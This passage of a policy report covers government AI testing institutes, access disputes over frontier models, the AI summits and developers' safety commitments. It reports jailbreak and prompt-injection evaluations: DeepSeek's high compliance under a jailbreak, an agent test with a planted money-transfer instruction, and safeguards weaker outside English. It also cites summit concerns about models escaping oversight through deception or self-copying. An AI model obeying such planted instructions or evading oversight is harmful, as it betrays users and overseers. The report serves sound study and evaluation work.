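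The UK government originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. It postponed the bill to align with the Trump administration's policy and to avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead proposed a broader bill that would also cover the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work. That probably made the bill harder to pass, since it tied the testing of frontier models to a separate argument with musicians and other artists. By September 2025 the government had not even opened a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.

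Public opinion does not seem to explain the delay. Mediafax cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which 88 per cent of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the next session of Parliament, contained no dedicated AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Burnham's government had still not introduced one by September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. It had also rejected a "kill switch" for turning off a model in an emergency. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill in September.

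A private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI did reach Parliament. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it. It had no government backing, and such bills rarely become law. On 30 November, when Burnham warned MPs that AI might escape human control, Downing Street promised to pass the cyber bill but announced no AI bill. The 2024 promise was therefore still unfulfilled at the start of December 2026.

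### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In the United States, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, gave the government an argument for using American products. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

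Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why it was dangerous to rely on foreign AI. In January the US Navy had already told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and in March several bureaus in Lutnick's department had banned it from government devices. The evaluation came too late to have caused these bans, but it could help agencies defend them.

The American institute's findings seem unlikely to lead to binding rules soon. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

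### Do institutes help governments act, or help them wait?

The British record suggests that an institute gives ministers knowledge they would otherwise lack. Kendall could cite a public body's test of Mythos, and Burnham had seen the Zero Energy results before he spoke to MPs, according to TRT Haber. AISI could also tell him how uncertain the evidence was. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that AISI's letter described the institute as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Developers selling products and campaigners promoting bills have more reason to omit such uncertainty.

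It is harder to say how much this knowledge changed what ministers did. Burnham had also heard that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so he would probably have taken some action even without AISI's letter.

A less favourable view is that institutes let governments put off regulation. When an MP asked in May 2026 how the government was ensuring that AI was developed responsibly, Narayan named AISI first. Westminster Brief records that he then mentioned the private AI assurance industry and regulation "at the point of use", meaning rules for those who use AI rather than those who build it. A minister can thus point to an institute instead of proposing a law. AISI's findings also put little direct pressure on ministers to legislate. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives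 clearest picture yet* states that AISI's Trends Report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

There is little evidence that AISI caused the delay. The reported reasons were American policy and the fear of losing investment. The narrow bill also depended on AISI to run the tests, and a country without such a body would find that kind of law harder to enforce. LabourList makes a similar point in proposing AISI as the future regulator. Governments elsewhere often have no such law either, as Schwab and colleagues found, even when they have no institute of AISI's size to point to.

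AISI has probably made it easier for ministers to defend delaying the bill. If an official said that ministers dropped it because voluntary testing seemed good enough, that would be evidence that AISI also contributed to the delay. Ministers may also have hesitated because AISI has access to models only with developers' consent and could lose it in a dispute over a new law.

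## Who decides whether an institute can test a model?

The developer decides whether AISI or CAISI can test an unreleased model, and in 2026 the US government began to influence that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so US officials can affect what AISI can test in London. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep other new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

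An institute can test an open model without the developer's permission. AISI can also test a closed model once it is on general sale, but it may have only a customer's access, without the inside information that helped testers find flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a developer releases a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, an institute outside that group cannot test it.

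### What the voluntary agreements grant

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

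When CAISI announced further agreements in May 2026, it said that developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also said that experts from other parts of government can take part and that some testing can take place in classified environments, where testers can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons without revealing it to the developer. CAISI said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a worrying result can still release the model unchanged.

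AISI's arrangements are voluntary too, and in both countries the developer chooses which version to send, how long before release to send it, and how much to reveal about its safeguards. Neither CAISI nor the Congressional Research Service mentions a penalty for withholding a model, or a rule for deciding which new models are major. That could matter for an update such as Mythos 5.1, which a company might describe as a small change to a model the institute has already seen.

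An agreement can therefore stop working without anyone cancelling it if the developer does not send its next model. Developers have reasons to keep cooperating. Government testers have found flaws that company staff missed, and refusing a test gives politicians an argument for making tests compulsory. But these reasons count for less when the company's own government asks it to refuse, since an American developer has more to lose from a dispute with the US government than from one with the British government.

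### The American institute after a change of government

President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, but the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up, kept operating. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

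The testing agreements also continued, but OpenAI and Anthropic had to renegotiate them to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the companies Tom's Hardware listed, although the publication concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

Anthropic's agreement is the best evidence that the arrangement was durable. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved when CAISI announced the renegotiated agreement. Evidently, both Anthropic and the government wanted the tests to continue during a serious dispute about something else.

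By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. CAISI did not say how many took place before release, or how many led a developer to change anything.

The institute's core work also stayed much the same, as it still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. However, the Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in American policy from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI now also informs the government about "the state of international AI competition", which helps explain its interest in DeepSeek.

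CAISI lost some independence from politics. White House officials pushed out a newly appointed director, Collin Burns, after four days. The institute had stopped publishing its research by November. No statute protects its mission, so another commerce secretary could change it again. The institute probably survived because the new administration also wanted to know what the models could do to national security. Publication was affected most, and administrations may differ more on whether the public should see the results.

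### Executive Order 14409

The day before CAISI announced the new agreements, news reports said the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider a compulsory review of models before release. Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The order calls any model above the process's threshold a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models are above the threshold.

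A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could start testing at the beginning of September, about two months before ordinary customers get the model. But the order sets no separate testing period for a developer that skips the trusted partners and releases a model directly to the public.

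The threshold also concerns only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. CAISI has a small part in the scheme. The order gives the decision about each model to the NSA, but requires the responsible agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

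The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with federal funding and security clearance check the standards, and accepts that this would take time and money.

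There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass published tests, and the test tasks might help attackers. That argument hardly applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the Federation wants NIST to publish.

### An order that was not voluntary

Executive Order 14409 created no compulsory licence, but the government kept its other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

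Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), US senators complained that the department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and had then negotiated with Anthropic in private for 18 days.

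Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety.

The ban came too late to stop AISI from testing the models before release. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI was also running Mythos 5 in late July, when the model attacked a real software project. But the ban showed American developers that their government could cut off foreign users almost at once, so a company had reason to treat a White House official's later request about foreign access as more than a suggestion.

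### The unpublished testing framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order required. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials also would not say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

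The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the administration had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. Large companies that had read the rules could prepare for them, while a smaller competitor might not know that the rules would apply to its model.

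Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal bodies for the unclassified parts of the framework. It argued that the public could not tell how companies were selected or what legal authority the reviews had, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House replied that some parts needed to stay secret and it had no plan to broadcast information merely because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy wanted the documents by 30 September. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists still found no public criteria for trusted partners, and no published version of the framework seems to have appeared since.

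RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats American control of model access as part of a wider process called securitisation, in which officials describe an issue as so dangerous that a small group must handle it without the usual debate and disclosure. The secrecy makes it very hard to judge whether the framework reduces risk, because outsiders cannot establish whether a company took part, how long the review lasted or whether anyone acted on the findings.

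In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September, participating companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government auditor and no single method of testing. A company could apparently keep this promise without involving CAISI or AISI.

### How Britain lost access to a model

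British officials were worried about losing access to the newest models before they lost any. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's reporting.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. It said that only American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper claimed that this was the first time a developer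 had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American bodies did have access. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model from AISI, but they had no confirmation.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra, and that its relationships with developers let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to warn ministers about what AI can do, because rival models often reach similar abilities within months. But safeguards differ between companies, and testing Astra does nothing to fix a flaw in Mythos 5.1, so the defence is poor if the aim is to repair safeguards.

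On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report.

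This was reportedly a request for a delay, but a delay could have the same effect as a refusal. If American officials finish their review the day before a model goes on sale, AISI gets it at about the same time as the public, and the developer cannot fix anything AISI finds before customers start using the model. It is unclear how the official's statement fits with AISI's early access to Astra. American officials may have reviewed Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

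The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the AI minister, announced that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. ANI reports that he mentioned talks at the United Nations and at King Charles's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

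### What is confirmed about the dispute

Anthropic and AISI both said publicly that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out, and Narayan said publicly that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October. The evidence for the White House request is weaker because the sources are anonymous. Politico cited two, and Business Standard reported that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately.

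Narayan's speech indirectly supports those reports, since he would have had little reason to discuss access with the US government if the companies alone controlled it. But he spoke of retaining access, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that the US reversed its position, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

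AISI's results of 1 December covered GPT-6.2 Astra, so AISI had received at least one newer OpenAI model by then, though not necessarily before its release. It remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Narayan did not promise that the new arrangement would last. He said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. No published agreement seems to prevent the White House from making the same request about the next model.

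MPs questioned the companies on 13 October. Their committee had said beforehand that it might ask whether the law should require safety testing before release, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). OpenAI's representative told MPs that the company could stop training a model or decide not to release it if AISI or the intelligence agencies reported a danger. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both also warned that they could not always switch off a model running on another company's computers. The developers would still judge what counted as convincing, and AISI would struggle to produce such evidence about a model it had never received.

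### The European Commission's legal power

The European Commission can require a developer to give it access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the developer's documents are not enough to show that the developer is obeying the Act, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

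It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power. The best documented case of European access in 2026 came through negotiation. In late May, after the EU lobbied for access, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the American export restrictions complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1.

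Britain's voluntary relationships had worked faster, since AISI had seen Mythos before its release. But the comparison is not a fair test of the European law, because the negotiations began before the Commission could enforce Article 92, and ENISA does not hold that power. The prospect of a formal demand may have encouraged Anthropic to settle in August or September, though there is no direct evidence of that.

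The AI Act is also limited to models that developers place on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand access to it. A British law requiring tests before a model went on sale in Britain would likewise not cover a model offered only abroad.

Such a law could still keep an untested model off the British market, which AISI cannot do. It would work less well if the US government banned a developer from sharing the model with foreign testers. The developer would then have to break American rules, break British rules or stop selling the model in Britain. If the developer stopped selling it there, people in Britain would lose its benefits, but a criminal using it from another country could still attack them.

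## What have the AI summits produced?

The four AI summits have produced non-binding declarations, a recurring scientific report on AI risk, and a network of government institutes that develops shared testing methods. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments described severe risks and began to plan for them. They wrote very little about such risks in Paris and nothing in New Delhi.

### Bletchley and Seoul

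In November 2023 the United States, Britain and China endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns that the most capable models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that does not act as people intend. They promised to build a shared understanding of the science and to develop policies suited to each country. They set no deadlines for this work but planned to meet again in 2024.

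A smaller group made more specific plans on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, they agreed that it was important to test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release. Governments also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where people would use the model. Britain launched AISI as its contribution. AISI and its American counterpart later tested unreleased models, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked for AISI's access to be delayed, which went against the plan to cooperate.

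At Seoul in May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from a larger group signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had, including a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

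The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added protections. One threshold might be the ability to guide a person without laboratory training through making a known virus. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. No other summit text comes as close to defining when a model is too dangerous to release without protections.

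### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), one short paragraph is about trust and safety. The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", such as false or misleading content. Most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, energy and economic development.

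The summit launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. They also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. These may be worthwhile, but none is tasked with testing models for dangerous abilities.

China and India signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The statement therefore lacked the support of the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and Britain, which has the best-funded institute. The newspaper counted 58 signatory countries on the day, and three days later TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave a total of 61.

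Both absentees endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The number of endorsing countries and organisations grew from 88 to 91. The latter figure comes from *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) by Brookings, an American think tank whose staff attended the summit. The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including Russia and Iran.

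The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in that copy, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers recognised the importance of secure AI and of voluntary, industry-led measures. They also noted the creation of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that any country can use. The commons could help a small testing team, but developers have no duty to use it or to act on what others find with it.

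| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | US | UK | China | Severe risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons, escape from human oversight, planned thresholds |
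| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

### How a non-binding summit could lower risk

Nobody can fine a government for ignoring a summit declaration, but a summit might still reduce national risk if it led governments to create new institutions or gave companies a deadline they would be embarrassed to miss. It could also put rival governments in contact and give all of them the same facts.

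The summits have had more success with institutions than with anything else. Other countries followed Britain in opening AI safety institutes, and leaders at the Seoul summit said they aimed to connect them. But Britain already had the Frontier AI Taskforce, so it would probably have had some kind of testing body without the Bletchley summit. Bletchley more plausibly affected how soon Britain's AISI opened and how many other countries copied it.

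Deadlines have worked less well for governments than for companies. The companies that made promises at Seoul had until the Paris summit to publish safety policies, and ministers had until then to propose thresholds, but the Paris statement did not mention the ministers' deadline. Each summit has a new host with its own priorities, so a deadline set at one meeting depends on the next host wanting to discuss it, and France focused its summit on other subjects.

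China took part in the Bletchley summit, which was promising, and endorsed three of the four main texts. But it did not take part in the session on testing, and it has no institute in the network. The only texts that both the United States and China endorsed were those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and the New Delhi text does not discuss severe risk. Their officials may have had useful private conversations at these meetings, but the declarations are poor evidence of that.

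### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' main attempt to establish shared facts is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report that governments agreed to at Bletchley. A panel of international experts led by Yoshua Bengio produces it independently. An interim edition, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in time for the Seoul summit. Ministers in Seoul expected the full edition before the Paris summit. Britain released another edition before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it.

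The 2026 edition reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, including systems that act on a user's behalf. According to Brookings, it also covers practical measures such as model testing and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a particular step if a test finds a particular ability. For example, a developer might promise to delay a release if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Brookings found the report concrete about testing, and clear about the weakness of current benchmarks and the gaps in the evidence.

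Such a report could be most valuable to governments that have no testers of their own and might otherwise depend on companies and campaigners for information. It is hard to show that governments have used it. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use assessments like this one to guide and align their policies. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report, although the experts had timed editions for both summits.

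Officials may read the report without citing it. Better evidence would be a government document that gave the report as the reason for a decision, especially a decision that reversed an earlier plan. The advice that Andy Burnham cited to MPs in November 2026 came directly from AISI.

The report may also face competition from the United Nations. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI, which would have the advantage of representing many more countries. But two panels could divide the attention of the same experts and officials.

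### The network of institutes

The institutes formally established their network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

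The American government also has political aims for the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Such aims make the network unlikely to become a channel between the United States and China.

#### Joint tests

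Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a November 2024 "proof-of-concept" that tested one model (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

Singapore led the second, published in February 2025, which examined whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. This is a security issue as well as a fairness issue, because a criminal who is refused in English can ask again in another language. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though generally within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection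 against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

These results are only indicative because the testers did one run per language and had few human reviewers for most languages. They also anonymized the two models' results, so readers cannot tell whether Mistral or Google has more to fix.

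The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. In one type of task, a user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent failed if it carried out any part of the planted instruction or refused the harmless task. The testers simulated the tools so that no one could lose real money. Human reviewers examined the agent's actions as well as its final answer. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that a test of the answer alone can miss risks in how the agent reached it.

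The testers then compared the human verdicts with those of two other AI models. If a model could judge the results reliably, institutes could run far more tests for the same money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the exercise was meant to improve methods and that the models' results were not the main focus.

There seems to be no public evidence that a developer changed a model because of these joint tests. The known fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic came from their direct work with AISI and CAISI. The joint tests may have improved smaller institutes' skills, but they have become less frequent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no published joint test after the one in July 2025, and the United States did not take part in that test.

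#### Guidance on testing

In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on, including that evaluators should decide what to measure before they begin and should report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and the network delivered it in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance after a meeting in Seoul, and the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) followed on 24 July.

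The guidance is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and score the answers by computer. It recommends keeping some questions or answers private, because a model trained on them may score higher than it should, and checking a sample of the automatic scores against human judgement. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do should adjust their prompts until it performs at its best, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

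NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives sensible advice for a new testing team, but it covers a fairly small part of safety testing. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and it doesn't explain how to interpret results. The excluded methods exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and measured how much a model could help a non-expert plan work with viruses. The network intends to cover agents next, and that guidance would have a better chance of reducing severe risk.

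### The move from safety to adoption

The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but the hosts of the last two replaced "Safety" with "Action" and "Impact". India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". American officials used it to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. At the Paris summit the year before, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

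This looks like a waste to anyone who hoped the summits would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Governments left Seoul with a description of severe risk and an unfinished plan to define thresholds for it. They dropped the subject from their declarations not long before AISI's 2026 cyber tests strengthened the evidence of severe risk. Heads of government rarely meet to discuss AI, so it may be hard to get their attention for the subject again.

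The change also had advantages. Bletchley involved only 28 countries, although the harms its signatories described may affect people everywhere. India was the first host from the Global South, and Brookings attributes the new agenda partly to a widespread fear of exclusion from AI's benefits. A government that gets nothing from AI has less reason to hire and train staff who understand it. Broader participation could therefore create support for safety measures later. It also brought the United States back after its refusal in Paris.

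So far, though, the wider group has agreed to much less. There is no sign that its size has produced any new measure against severe risk, and faster adoption may increase the harm when something goes wrong. But the French and Indian hosts are not solely to blame. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Even a host determined to finish the work on thresholds would probably not have won American agreement.

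### The objection from poorer countries

Critics in and outside the Global South also argue that rich countries decide which harms are on the agenda, and that problems already affecting poorer countries receive too little attention. This criticism applies to the early summits too. The UN Secretary-General warned in a speech that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" and that AI could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots".

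The Bletchley signatories did mention bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, so the objection applies more strongly to what governments built afterwards. Kenya is the only African member of the network. Its institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the test of agents, covering dangers such as phishing and impersonation that are common for people with a phone and a bank account. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore ran these tasks and scored them with its own tools. They also note that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili, but had little control over the scoring.

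National income does not fully explain this division of work, since there is also no record of Canada's institute running models in any of the exercises. The published documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test.

The New Delhi agenda addresses only part of the objection. Cheaper access to AI would let more Kenyans use it, but would not give Kenya's institute the means to test how it behaves in Kiswahili. Rich and poor countries can also have the same interests, as they do with fraud. If a model refuses to write a phishing message in English but writes one in Kiswahili, the developer's safeguard has failed, and Kenyans are the most likely victims.

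### The meetings planned for 2027

Switzerland has announced that it will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, Brookings reported in March 2026. That year, Britain is also due to hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham called for global action on AI in November 2026, and the presidency would let him put thresholds for dangerous models back on leaders' agenda. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there as easily as at an AI summit.

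## Did companies keep the promises they made at the summits?

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Most of these frameworks are vague, and companies have since weakened many of their terms, apparently without penalty. But the commitments probably pushed several companies to write their first framework. California law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

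### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without protections. Each also promised to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if it could not, including, "in the extreme", not developing or releasing the model.

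Suppose a company's threshold is a model that can shut down a power grid without human help. If a new model can do this and testers keep getting past its safeguards, the company must not release it, and may have to stop developing it.

The companies also promised to report publicly on all this and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess their models. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework covering these points.

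The text gives companies a lot of discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds and can withhold some commercially sensitive details. Its approach "may evolve", as long as it explains the changes publicly. Companies need to consider outsiders' test results only "as appropriate", and nobody is assigned to judge whether a company has kept its word. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters have the clearest role. Britain helped to arrange the promise but gained no right under it to test an American model.

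### Which companies published a framework

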